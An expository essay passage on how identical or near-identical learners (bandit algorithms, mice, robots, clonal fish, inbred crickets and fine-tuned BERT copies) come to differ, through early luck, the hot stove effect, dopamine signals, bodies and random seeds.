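A learner cannot pull a lever slightly, so each pull of A has a fixed cost. A seller who can choose any price could experiment more cheaply by changing the price a little, but the seller's learning can also stop. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives an example in which the seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct. At price p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under one curve and 0.8 − 0.3p under the other. At a price of 1, both probabilities are 0.5, so sales at that price don't help the seller tell which curve is correct.

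Suppose the seller always chooses the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer. If the seller gives the second curve a probability of two-thirds, that price is exactly 1. As the seller's belief approaches two-thirds, the price approaches 1 and each sale becomes less informative, so the belief can get stuck there. The best price is about 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second. By charging 1, the seller loses 8 per cent of the possible revenue under the first curve and 6 per cent under the second.

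Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, explained how such a trap can draw a learner in. A step towards the uninformative choice makes the next steps smaller, while a step away makes them larger, so the learner drifts in more easily than out. They proved that these traps can catch even learners who plan optimally, if they care only a little about the future. For a learner who cares a great deal about it, choices that give almost no information are generally a mistake. The trap also disappears if the learner's choices respond strongly enough to small changes in belief. Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991), in *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, found that whether a learner eventually reaches the highest payoff depends on local features of the payoffs, such as whether they change smoothly from one action to the next.

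In Keskin and Zeevi's model, a learner that treats its current estimate as certain can get stuck on a mistaken estimate even when the quantity it is estimating keeps fluctuating. It escapes if that quantity drifts away from the uninformative point quickly enough.

### The hot stove effect

Learners correct overestimates more easily than underestimates. A learner that overestimates a lever keeps pulling it and discovers the mistake, but one that underestimates a lever leaves it alone, so the mistake persists. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a book chapter, gives the example of a diner who does not go back to a good restaurant after a bad meal, but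 does go back to a bad restaurant after a lucky good meal and is disappointed.

The bias remains even if the learner goes on sampling an option that it dislikes, as long as it does so less often. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, calculated its size for a learner that samples one option in two stages. The payoffs follow a bell curve with a true mean of zero and standard deviation σ. The learner first takes k samples. If their average is above a threshold c, it takes a high number of further samples, h. Otherwise it takes a low number, l. Its final belief is the plain average of everything it has seen, and the expected value of that belief is

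E = −[σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h))] × e^(−c²k/2σ²)

In Denrell's example, the true value is zero and samples have a standard deviation of 1. Each learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The calculated mean of the learners' final beliefs is −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of learners end with a belief below zero.

The learners' estimates are biased, even though they calculate averages correctly, because bad starts have more weight than good ones. Fewer payoffs follow a bad start, so it has more effect on the final average. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more with an expected total of zero bring the expected average down to 2/12, or 1/6. If the first two average −1, one more payoff brings the expected average only to −2/3. About a fifth of the learners who start with a negative average end with a positive one, while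 more than a third of those who start with a positive average end with a negative one.

Denrell proved that if a better first impression leads to more sampling, the average belief is too low, whatever the distribution of payoffs. This is also true of learners that give more weight to recent payoffs. If a learner instead takes more samples after a bad start, its beliefs are too high on average.

A plain average doesn't account for small samples being less reliable than large ones. A Bayesian learner does, because it starts from a prior and moves further from it as evidence accumulates. Denrell proved that if many such learners each study a different option, and know the distribution the options came from, their final beliefs have no bias on average. Yet if both the payoffs and the options' true means follow bell curves, and learners sample more after a good start, most of them end up believing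 that their own option is worse than average, even though they all know that only half the options are.

These two results are compatible because the optimistic beliefs are more extreme. A learner with a low opinion of its option has taken few samples of it, so its belief stays close to the prior, while a learner with a high opinion has taken many and can be confident that its option is very good. For example, if six learners believed their options were worth −2 and four believed theirs were worth +3, the average belief would be zero even though most beliefs were negative.

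### Caution without a dislike of risk

In Denrell's formula, the bias grows with σ. Raising σ from 1 to 5 lowers the mean belief in the example from −0.141 to −0.705. An option with variable payoffs is more likely to give a misleadingly bad first impression, which an option with a fixed payoff cannot do. In 2007, Denrell used this logic to show how a risk-neutral learner, which cares only about average payoffs, can look risk-averse. It appears to prefer a certain reward to a gamble with the same average because it has had bad luck with gambles and has not tried them again.

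*Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) proves that a common learning program called ε-greedy behaves this way. The program usually pulls the lever with the highest average reward so far, but with a small probability ε it pulls a lever at random. It is not designed to favour or avoid risk. Suppose a safe lever always gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. If ε shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the program never stops making random pulls, the probability that it chooses the safe lever approaches 1.

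While the risky lever's average is above zero, the program pulls it in almost every round, so the total of its payoffs changes quickly and soon falls below zero. The program then pulls it only when exploring, so the total changes slowly and stays negative for a long time. As ε shrinks, the total is below zero in nearly all rounds. In simulations, the program favoured the safe lever for a long time even when the risky one was better on average. Haupt and Narayanan warn that a lending program could likewise turn down applicants with uneven credit histories who are just as likely to repay as others.

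The hot stove effect may explain some human caution too. Denrell and March point out that learning from success could produce both risk aversion and resistance to change, which people usually attribute to the traits of individuals, organisations or cultures. Denrell cites evidence that the effect helps explain how company executives take risks and why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Someone who decides not to trust a colleague will not find out that the colleague would have kept a promise.

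Avoidance learned this way is still a disposition, but it may be less general than a dislike of risk. A learner that dislikes risk would avoid a new risky lever from the start, whereas an ε-greedy learner would try it as readily as a safe one and probably abandon it later. If someone told both learners the true payoff rates, only the one that dislikes risk would have a reason to keep preferring the safe lever.

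### Shared tilts and individual differences

Learners' own choices can push most of a group in the same direction, make its members differ from one another, or both. Only the differences between learners could contribute to personality. Haupt and Narayanan's program shows only the first effect, since nearly every copy chooses the safe lever in the long run. The greedy learners with two equally good levers show only the second, since they form lasting individual preferences but the group as a whole favours neither lever. Denrell's example shows both, since most learners end below zero but 41.3 per cent do not.

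More exploration reduces the differences between learners. If one lever is better, every ε-greedy learner that never stops exploring will eventually favour it, whatever happened in its first few rounds. But when the levers are equally good, these learners still tend to prefer the safer one. Removing this preference requires changing how they use their data or which options they explore.

Haupt and Narayanan describe two such changes. One is to divide each payoff by the square root of the probability with which the program chose that lever. A payoff from a lever that the program had a 1 per cent chance of pulling then counts ten times as much. If two levers are equally good but only one is safe, a program that explores enough ends up choosing each lever half the time. A full statistical correction would divide by the probability itself, but in simulations this made the program favour the risky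 lever.

The other change makes the learner optimistic about options it has seldom tried. The program adds a bonus of ρ√(ln t / N) to each lever's average, where t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times it has pulled that lever, and ρ sets the strength of the optimism. With ρ = 2, after 100 rounds, a lever tried once gets a bonus of 4.3 and a lever tried 99 times gets 0.43. A neglected lever's bonus grows until the program tries it again, so one early failure cannot exclude the lever forever. Haupt and Narayanan proved that enough optimism of this kind removes the tilt for any number of equally good options.

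Banihashem and colleagues showed that a learner with a fixed amount of optimism can still settle on the worse option, though the chance of this falls exponentially as optimism increases. Optimism has to grow over time to rule this out. Among the customers they modeled, a small share of optimists provides most of the benefit because everyone else reads their reviews.

Forgetting can help as well. Denrell and March found that learners choose risky and new options more often when they adapt slowly or imprecisely, or remember less reliably. However, such learners are also more likely to persist with options that really are bad. In Keskin and Zeevi's model, a learner that suitably limits how far back its memory goes avoids incomplete learning without deliberate experiments.

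Information about the options not taken weakens both effects more directly. If the learner sees what each lever would have paid in every round, the number of samples no longer depends on its choices, so h equals l in Denrell's formula and the bias is zero. Greedy learners would all come to prefer A when it pays 0.6 and B pays 0.5. If the levers were equally good, each learner's preference could last a long time, but it would always switch eventually as one average overtook the other. If the learners also saw the same payoffs, they would have the same averages and differ only in how they broke ties.

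Most learners outside the laboratory do not get this information. A diner cannot taste the meals at the restaurants they passed up, and a mouse whose early rewards led it to one strategy does not find out what another would have earned. Exploration can partly make up for this, but each exploratory choice means giving something up, and a learner with limited time does well to stop exploring before it has corrected every mistake.

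## How reward history, senses and bodies lead to different strategies

Early luck can determine which lever a greedy learner keeps pulling, and it also affects how mice learn. In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) trained 40 mice on one task for weeks. The mice that mastered the task reached similar accuracy with different strategies, which depended on biases they had shown in the first few days.

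Each mouse sat in front of a screen with its front paws on a small steering wheel. A striped pattern appeared on the left or the right, and the mouse earned a drop of water by turning the wheel to move the pattern to the centre. On some trials the screen stayed blank, and turning the wheel in either direction had a 50 per cent chance of earning water. The experimenters never made the task easier or harder, so any change in a mouse's behaviour came from its own learning. Thirty of the mice reached at least 70 per cent accuracy, after a median of 19 days and 3,376 trials.

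### Equal scores from different strategies

In the first days, the mice ignored the position of the pattern. Many favoured one direction, usually more strongly as the days passed. Their accuracy stayed at 50 per cent, but they responded faster and so earned more water per minute.

Later, their choices began to depend on the patterns. Some mice learned what the patterns on both sides meant, while others learned about only one side. A "right-associating" mouse, for example, chose right when it saw a pattern on the right and otherwise chose left. This worked because the screen never showed two patterns at once, so when there was nothing on the right, left was at least as good a choice.

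Three invented mice show how such strategies can produce the same score. The numbers give the percentage of trials on which each mouse chooses right:

| Strategy | Pattern on the left | Blank screen | Pattern on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Right-associating | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Left-associating | 20 | 80 | 80 |

All three are correct on 80 per cent of the trials with a pattern. They differ only when the screen is blank, where neither choice is better. The right-associating mouse treats a pattern on the left like a blank screen, which is how the researchers recognised the strategy. Real mice lay on a continuum between these extremes.

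### Early bias and later strategy

Mice that favoured the right at first tended to become right-associating, and those that favoured the left tended to become left-associating. A likely reason is that a mouse that mostly turns right soon has plenty of evidence that right turns are rewarded when the pattern is on the right, but little evidence about left turns.

The mice with the strongest early bias ended up reversing it. Once a mouse had linked the right-hand pattern to turning right, it turned left on everything else, including blank screens. Its early preference still helped predict what it would do weeks later. Repeatability can miss this kind of consistency, because an experimenter who measured only the mouse's preference on blank trials in the first and last weeks would find opposite results and might conclude that it had no lasting disposition.

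Liebana and colleagues compared several models of the mice's choices to find the source of the early bias. The best explanation combined uneven rewards with an initial preference, such as handedness. The rewards were uneven by chance, because the order of the patterns and the rewards on blank trials were random. The researchers found no sign that the mice saw better on one side. The biases appeared before the patterns had any effect on choices, and in those first days the mice's pupil and licking responses were similar for patterns on either side. The researchers acknowledge that some mice may have been confused about where the patterns were, and that starting with the full task may have produced stronger biases than gradual training would.

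### What dopamine taught the mice

Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain. Many dopamine cells respond to a reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. An unexpected drop of water causes a burst of dopamine, while a fully expected drop causes little change.

Liebana and colleagues measured dopamine every day in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps animals learn actions. At first, dopamine rose when water arrived but not when a pattern appeared. As the mice learned, the response to patterns grew and the response to water shrank. In one-sided mice, however, only the pattern they used produced a strong response. Water still caused a large burst after the other pattern, even when the mice were just as accurate on that side. This dopamine signal therefore didn't reflect the absence of the pattern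 they used, although the mice took that absence into account when choosing.

Two experiments tested whether dopamine caused the learning. In five mice, the researchers used light to suppress dopamine release in this region throughout training. These mice still developed biases and became faster, but their accuracy stayed near 50 per cent. They needed the dopamine to link patterns to choices, but not to form a preference for one direction.

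In five other mice, which had already become one-sided, the researchers used light to trigger dopamine release after wrong choices. Accuracy fell only for the pattern the mouse used. When they gave water instead, behaviour changed on every kind of trial, most of all for the pattern the mouse did not use. The same burst of dopamine can therefore affect learning differently depending on the mouse's strategy. This may help a one-sided strategy last, since bursts that follow the unused pattern do little to make the mouse start using it.

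### Why learning slows down and then divides

The researchers reproduced these results with a small artificial neural network. Its inputs are the left pattern, the right pattern and a constant signal representing everything that stays the same from trial to trial. Its outputs are predictions of the rewards for turning left and for turning right. Two layers of connections with adjustable strengths, called weights, link the inputs to the outputs.

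A simplified calculation shows why having two layers matters. Suppose an input's influence is the product of two weights, and its correct influence is 1. Each update changes each weight by a tenth of the prediction error multiplied by the other weight. If both weights are 0.01, one update raises them to about 0.011, and their product grows by about 0.00002. If both are 0.5, one update raises the product from 0.25 to about 0.29, an increase nearly 2,000 times as large. Learning is therefore very slow at first, and an input with a small head start can become influential long before the others.

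The network slows down in this way near several *saddle points*. At a saddle point the average update is zero, but a small push in some directions grows. A mountain pass has the same shape, so a ball that rolls down to it from the ridge slows there and then speeds up as it drops into a valley.

A simulated mouse with a slight rightward bias first learns to turn right whatever it sees. It then learns that right turns are rewarded when the pattern is on the right. As this link grows stronger, the network overestimates the reward on those trials, and correcting the error lowers the reward it expects from right turns in general. It begins to turn left when the right-hand pattern is absent, which makes it right-associating. Each of these stages lies near a saddle point. Simulations with a leftward bias go through the mirror image of these stages, and those with little bias take a more direct route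 to the balanced strategy. Some simulations stay close to an early saddle point and never master the task, as may have happened to the ten mice that failed after more than 4,300 trials.

A network with one layer learned only balanced strategies and had no slow start. The result also depends on other wiring details, since a version that connected every input to every unit in the middle layer did not match the mice.

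One-sided strategies may be temporary. A pattern on the left guarantees water for a left turn, while a blank screen leads to water only half the time, so a learner that ignores the left-hand pattern chooses well but mispredicts its rewards. In the model, these errors can eventually push a one-sided learner towards using both patterns, though only after a long delay. In the mice, the asymmetry often persisted as training continued, but the training lasted only weeks.

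The mice had equal scores on this task, and their differences in strategy lasted for at least part of the training. The evidence comes from one task, so we don't know whether the strategies would carry over to others. Experimenters could test this by replacing the patterns with sounds and the wheel with two levers. If one-sidedness is a general way of solving problems, the same mice should again learn one cue and treat its absence as the other. If it came from early luck with the wheel, a one-sided mouse might well become balanced.

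### Differences that exist before training

Reward history is only one source of these differences. In *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues (2024) used nearly the same task and also found that some mice learned mainly about one side. A mouse's early bias predicted which side that would be, both in this study and in the later one by Liebana and colleagues, but it predicted the mouse's final bias only in the later one.

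These researchers also recorded dopamine activity before training, in a session where the mice saw each pattern 25 times but could not turn the wheel or earn a reward. Dopamine fibres in the dorsomedial striatum, a neighbouring region, already responded to the patterns, mainly to those on the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. The stronger a mouse's response in that session, the more its choices later came to depend on patterns on that side.

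This is compatible with the finding that early bias did not come from unequal sensory processing. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues found that the early visual response predicted how much a mouse learned about the patterns on one side, but not its bias towards one direction. A mouse could have a rightward bias because of lucky rewards and, separately, a dopamine system that responds strongly to patterns on the left. The two influences would then pull its learning in opposite directions.

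The studies disagree about one observation. Liebana and colleagues also recorded in the dorsomedial striatum and found no response to patterns in the first days. They suggest their patterns may not have been noticeable enough at that stage. Most of their mice saw patterns of at most 50 per cent contrast, whereas the earlier study used up to 100 per cent. The teams also used different methods, one measuring dopamine release and the other measuring activity in the fibres that release it. Repeating one experiment with the other's patterns and sensors would show whether either difference explains the mismatch.

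Both teams also stimulated dopamine fibres in this region just as a pattern appeared. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues found that performance improved on the stimulated side relative to the other, and concluded that the signal helps mice learn. Liebana and colleagues found that stimulation gradually produced a bias towards the stimulated side. Such a bias would also widen the performance gap between the sides, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from learning about the pattern itself.

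### Souris City

Watching a mouse alone at a wheel reveals little about whether a habit is part of something broader. In *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality*, Torquet, Marti and colleagues (2018) built a large enclosure called Souris City ("Mouse City"), where groups of about ten to twenty male mice lived for two to three months. The mice came from an inbred strain, so they were almost genetically identical. Each had a chip under its skin, and antennas recorded where it went and which other mice were nearby.

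To drink, a mouse had to go alone through a gate into a T-shaped maze and choose the left or right arm. In the main test, one arm held sugar water and the other plain water, and the experimenters swapped the bottles every three or four days. They measured each mouse's willingness to change sides with a switch rate:

switch rate = 100 − 2 × |L − 50|

L is the percentage of visits to the left arm. A mouse that uses both arms equally has a switch rate of 100, one that goes left 90 per cent of the time has a rate of 20, and one that always goes left has a rate of 0.

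The researchers divided 86 mice into three groups. High switchers followed the sugar from side to side, intermediate switchers did so less consistently, and 19 low switchers kept going to the same arm whatever it held. A mouse that never switches gets sugar water only about half the time, so the groups were not equally successful. The low switchers may have been worse at tracking the sugar or may have cared less about it. Their choices alone do not show which, so it remains unclear whether the groups were equally able.

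The evidence for carry-over is much better here than in the wheel experiments. Among 124 mice, those with low switch rates in the maze spent more time in groups and in the nest and feeding areas of their shared home, and visited the maze less often. In three groups of ten, mice that spent more time alone than their companions, or more often led than followed in chases, tended to keep doing so after the experimenters changed the drinks.

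After the behavioural tests, the researchers anaesthetised the mice and recorded from dopamine cells in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region involved in motivation. These cells fired faster, and more often in bursts, in low switchers than in high switchers. Because the researchers recorded only after the tests, they could not tell whether the difference in firing caused the difference in switching or resulted from it.

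To test how permanent the profiles were, the team regrouped 29 mice from two enclosures, housing the lowest switchers together and the highest switchers together. Three weeks later, each new group again contained low, intermediate and high switchers, and a mouse's old switch rate did not predict its new one. Mice that had moved to the other enclosure switched less than before, while those that had stayed switched more. The dopamine cells of the mice that moved also fired faster than those of the mice that stayed.

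A mouse's switching habit therefore lasted while its surroundings stayed the same, but changed when its companions did. Torquet and colleagues attribute the change to social relationships. The unfamiliar enclosure could explain part of the change in the mice that moved, but the residents also changed, and they had stayed in the same enclosure. If a person were cautious in one job and bold in the next, we might similarly ask whether the caution came from the person or only from the job.

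### Robots with the same learning program

Even inbred mice differ a little at birth, whereas researchers can give every robot exactly the same program. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) placed a dog-shaped Sony robot on a baby's play mat with some toys. The robot could turn its head, bash with a leg, or crouch and bite. It received no reward for any particular skill. Its program predicted the result of each action and favoured the kinds of action for which its predictions were improving fastest. Once the robot could predict the result of biting a toy, for example, those predictions stopped improving and the program favoured other actions.

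Each experiment with the real robot took hours, so the researchers recorded several thousand of its actions, built a simulation from them and ran the program 200 times. In a typical run the robot first looked around, then bit and bashed in all directions, and only later aimed these actions at the right toys. It followed this full sequence in 34 per cent of runs. In every run the robot reached a period of reliably biting the toy that could be bitten, and in 78 per cent it did the same with bashing. Biting usually came first, but in some runs bashing did.

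The runs diverged because the program judged its progress from its own experience, which began with random actions. *CURIOUS* (2018) describes the same effect in another simulated learner, where early chance events determined whether it first practised stacking objects or picking them up and placing them.

Such differences may not last. A robot that bites first and one that bashes first may end up with the same skills, and the program has the robot practice each skill less as it masters it. The order of learning then need not affect what the robot does later. The 44 runs without reliable bashing did end differently, but the difference was in ability, and more time might have removed it. Each run was followed only once, so it is also unclear whether the robot would develop a similar preference in a new playroom. *Unraveling phenotypic variation in multiscale behavioral dynamics* (2026) reports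 a related limit. It had only one recording of each animal, so it could not establish that an individual would behave the same way if recorded again.

Newer robot studies often report averages that hide differences between individual robots. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), for example, compares sets of ten robots with different levels of curiosity. The robots within a set differed in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. Robots without curiosity eventually followed unfamiliar instructions about as well as curious ones, but took much longer to learn. This comparison between groups doesn't show whether one curious robot differed from another. Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026), in *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, criticise reporting only the average or the best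 learner. They consider it an open question when a temporary divergence between identical learners becomes lasting individuality.

One recent simulation did find a stable difference. In *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model* (2026), a learning program controls a simulated infant's body and learns to roll over. Every trained copy rolled only to the left or only to the right. The paper describes this as a natural result of training that improves behaviour in small steps, and so tends to build on whichever direction works first. Most copies still used two or more patterns of movement, perhaps depending on their starting position. The side preference passes the test of persistence, but the result covers only rolling, and a copy that rolls to the left might still reach equally well with either hand.

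Such a difference doesn't have to arise, either. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that engineers can make independent training runs converge on similar behaviour, although this trades off against how much experience the learner needs.

### What a learner can see

A learner's senses affect which strategies it can use. In *Visuospatial Navigation Without Distance, Prediction, Integration, or Maps*, Govoni and Romanczuk (2024) trained small neural networks to steer a simulated animal to a hidden patch in a square arena. The animal could tell the four walls apart and see the direction of each, but not its distance. Training repeatedly varied the networks' weights and moved the weights towards the versions that reached the patch sooner.

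Animals with the same network design and the same task developed two main strategies. Some travelled in straight lines and made sharp turns when the corners of the arena reached certain positions in their view. Others kept looping and spinning while drifting towards the patch. The two strategies performed about equally well at their best.

The sharpness of the animals' vision changed how often each strategy appeared. Coarse vision favoured straight lines, which depend on a few distinct views, while finer vision favoured looping, which uses the whole range of views. The straight-line strategy did best with 8 lines of sight and the looping one with 16. When the researchers also let the animals see distances, a third strategy appeared, in which they went almost directly to the patch. This strategy was clearly better, and the animals that used it varied much less. Better information therefore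 reduced individuality by making one strategy superior to the others.

Both main strategies could develop in animals with identical senses, but their best scores came with different senses, because the looping strategy needed twice as many lines of sight to do as well as the straight-line one. When the researchers added noise to the animals' vision, the straight-line strategy became unreliable while the looping one kept working. Each trained animal used its strategy from starting points all over the arena, but its network no longer changed after training, so the strategy was guaranteed to persist. All the tests used the same kind of arena. Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues add that nobody has tested whether the variety remains when each animal learns from its own rewards instead of through selection among many variants.

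### Bodies that are never quite identical

Real robots of the same model also differ physically. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) lists manufacturing tolerances, calibration and sensors among the causes, and notes that motors wear and sensors drift with use. In *Individuality in Swarm Robots with the Case Study of Kilobots*, Raoufi, Romanczuk and Hamann (2023) measured such differences in Kilobots, simple robots designed to work in swarms. When programmed to go straight, each robot tended to curve in its own direction and by its own amount. Their light sensors also gave consistently different readings of the same light. Two robots programmed to turn whenever the reading falls below 500 may therefore act differently in the same spot.

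The researchers then simulated robots that search for the brightest point by moving forward while the light gets brighter and turning when it does not. If the program always turned right, robots that naturally curved right did better than those that curved left. If it turned either way with equal probability, robots with a moderate curve did better than perfectly straight ones. When the task was instead to cover as much ground as possible, the straight ones did best.

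A robot's curve carries over from one task to another because the robot uses the same motors in both. It is less stable over time, since one robot that went almost straight in its first run curved left in later ones. The curve is more like a limp than a strategy, and Adolphs and Xu would presumably treat it like running speed, which does not amount to personality on its own. But it could affect what a robot learns. Raoufi and colleagues predict, but did not test, that if each robot learned how often to turn right, those that curve left would settle on a lower rate than those that curve right.

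*SPACE* (2026) shows how closely learned behaviour can depend on a particular body. After learning from 50 demonstrations, a program controlling a robot arm lifted a box from the floor onto a desk in 98 per cent of attempts, but in only 18 per cent when it controlled a second arm of the same model. The commands it had learned suited the first arm's peculiarities, which might include wear or the tension of a cable. The second arm might need different commands just to move the box in the same way, so the result does not show that training a program separately on each arm would produce different strategies.

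## Chance differences in growth and in training

Two robot arms of the same model can differ in wear, and mice from one inbred strain can receive different rewards. To find out whether individuality appears without such differences, researchers have to give copies the same experience. They can only come close to this with animals, but with neural networks they can repeat the design and the training data exactly, so that only chance varies.

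### Fish that clone themselves

The Amazon molly is a small, all-female fish whose daughters are genetic copies of their mother. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) took newborn mollies from mothers who were sisters from a single brood. Sponge walls divided each home tank into four compartments, which let water and smells through but kept fish in different compartments from seeing or touching each other. Some fish lived alone from birth, while others first spent 7 or 28 days in a group of four. At seven weeks, each of the 94 fish swam alone in a bare round tank four times, and the researchers measured how far it went in five minutes.

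Among the fish that had always lived alone, about 30 per cent of the variation in behaviour came from differences between individuals. This share, called repeatability, was not far below the average for animal behaviour, but it should have been near 0 if lasting differences came only from genes and upbringing. The fish that had lived in groups differed from one another no more than the isolated fish did, and if anything slightly less.

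Because the tests took place at seven weeks, they could not show when the differences began. For *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) therefore moved 26 newborn mollies into identical separate tanks and photographed each one every three seconds, 11 hours a day, for 70 days. On the first day, the repeatability of swimming speed was already 0.65. Neither a fish's size nor its mother explained the differences.

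The first-day figure compares hours within a single day, and repeatability tends to be higher over short intervals. The following weeks provide better evidence that the differences last. A fish's speed in the first week predicted its speed in the tenth, and the gap between fast and slow fish gradually widened. As the fish grew older, their behaviour also became a better predictor of how they would behave later.

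Since the differences were present on the first day, they probably began before birth. The researchers suggest possible causes such as conditions inside the mother, chemical marks that affect which genes are active, and random events as the embryo develops. They also note that they could not fully control what each fish experienced between birth and its move to the tank. The widening gap suggests positive feedback, in which a fish's behaviour changes its body or surroundings in ways that strengthen the same behaviour. If so, the feedback did not work through growth, because growth rates explained almost none of the variation.

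Bierbach and colleagues concluded that individuality might be an inevitable result of development. This claim covers all complex animals, but their evidence came from one unusual species of fish.

### Inbred crickets

*Genetic and environmental sources of behavioural individuality* (Sweep, Royauté and Dochtermann, October 2026) found much less individuality among near-identical animals. The study compared five inbred lines of banded crickets with one outbred line. Each inbred line came from 23 generations of brother-sister mating and then about 50 generations of mating within the line, so its crickets were almost genetically identical. The outbred line descended from crickets caught in California in 2014 and kept its genetic variety. All the lines lived in the same room on the same diet. The researchers put each of the 238 crickets in an empty arena up to three times, for 220 seconds each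 time, and measured how far it walked.

Repeatability was 0.41 in the outbred crickets and 0.15 in the inbred ones. The inbred crickets differed less from one another, with a variance between individuals of 0.81 square metres, compared with 2.3 in the outbred crickets. Each one was also less consistent, with a variance within individuals of 4.6 square metres, compared with 3.4. The smaller variance between individuals accounts for most of the difference in repeatability. If the inbred crickets had been as consistent as the outbred ones, their repeatability would still have been only 0.81 / (0.81 + 3.4), or about 0.19.

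In three of the five inbred lines, the variance between individuals was close to zero. In the other two it was about half that of the outbred crickets. Sweep and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that outside crickets had bred with those two lines unnoticed. The two lines might also have genes that make development more variable, or small differences in conditions might have affected them. The researchers tested one of the two in winter, when the laboratory air is dry, but tested the other at the same time as a line that showed almost no variation.

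They give three main caveats. They had collected the data for other purposes, so the analysis was exploratory. The inbred and outbred lines had different ancestors, which may have differed in genetic variety from the start. There were nearly four times as many inbred crickets as outbred ones. The inbred figure is also quite uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.27. A few minutes of walking could easily fail to reveal small lasting differences that 70 days of filming would detect.

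Even so, the result counts against the idea that development always produces individuality as strong as the mollies'. Sweep and colleagues suggest that the mollies may be special because they reproduce by cloning. A mother's daughters have no genetic variety to ensure that some of them suit whatever conditions they meet, so evolution may have favoured another way of making them differ. But researchers have reported similar variation in other animals, including fruit flies and rodents, so cloning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

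The experiments gave these fish and crickets no problem to solve and measured only their activity. The 2022 study's other measures, such as how close a fish stayed to the walls, were so closely tied to swimming speed that they hardly count as separate traits. The mollies show that lasting differences can arise without different genes or any known difference in experience, but not that equally able solvers develop different methods.

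### One hundred copies of BERT

Researchers can build neural networks that are nearly identical and can solve problems. The random seed sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples, so researchers can change only the seed to find out how much of the network's behaviour depends on chance.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, did this with BERT, a language model from Google. They took 100 copies with the same weights, already trained on a large body of text, and trained each one further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the examples varied.

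On new examples like those in training, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and any two gave the same answer 93 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. For instance, "the judge thanked the singer" does not imply "the singer thanked the judge". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, scores ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

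The following table gives the lowest and highest scores for the five kinds of pair in this group, with invented examples:

| First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow | Lowest score (%) | Highest score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge thanked the singer. | The singer thanked the judge. | 0 | 66 |
| The judge beside the cook thanked the singers. | The singers thanked the cook. | 4 | 76 |
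| The judges thanked the cook who the singers saw. | The cook thanked the singers. | 9 | 67 |
| The judges thanked the cook and the singers. | The cook thanked the singers. | 12 | 72 |
| The judges were thanked by the singers. | The judges thanked the singers. | 0 | 4 |

Two strategies explain most of this. One is a word-overlap heuristic, which assumes that one sentence follows from another if all its words appear in the other. The second strategy makes some use of grammar, such as who did what to whom. The overlap heuristic usually works on ordinary examples, because a sentence made of the same words often does follow. If only 100 of 10,000 ordinary examples had misleading overlap, a copy that got all of those wrong would score just one percentage point lower than a copy that got them all right.

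A copy's strategy also carried over from one kind of sentence to another. The copies' average scores over the five kinds ranged from 5 to 55 per cent. The lowest scores in the table also average 5 per cent, so the worst copy must have been at or near the bottom on every kind. The best copy must have averaged about 68 per cent on the first four kinds, where the highest scores average 70, so it was close to the top on all four.

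The copies shared other habits. Every one failed on nearly all the passive sentences in the last row. Most accepted that "the singer danced" follows from "the cook near the singer danced", because the shorter sentence appears inside the longer one.

The copies scored within about a percentage point of each other on ordinary sentences. The copies that used grammar did better on the misleading ones, but even the best scored only modestly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

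### Why many solutions fit equally well

Training is like walking downhill in a landscape where each place is a set of weights and the height is the error. Every walk ends in the same valley if there is only one, but if there are many of about the same depth, the starting point and the order of the steps determine which one a walk ends in.

McCoy and colleagues think BERT's landscape has many such valleys. The ordinary examples do not settle whether the network should use word overlap or grammar, just as Ana's and Ben's berries fit several rules. The network has no strong inductive bias toward either, so chance determines which it uses. The researchers suggest that a stronger bias, or training examples that cover more kinds of sentence, would make the copies more alike.

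Later work supports this picture. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, report that another team found the grammar users and the overlap users in separate valleys. To find where in the network the two groups diverge, Brown and colleagues joined the early layers of one copy to the late layers of another and tested the combination on ordinary examples. If the join was in roughly the first three-quarters of the network, the combination worked almost as well as the originals. Later joins lowered accuracy when the copies came from different groups, but not when they came from the same group. So the two groups process sentences similarly until the last few layers.

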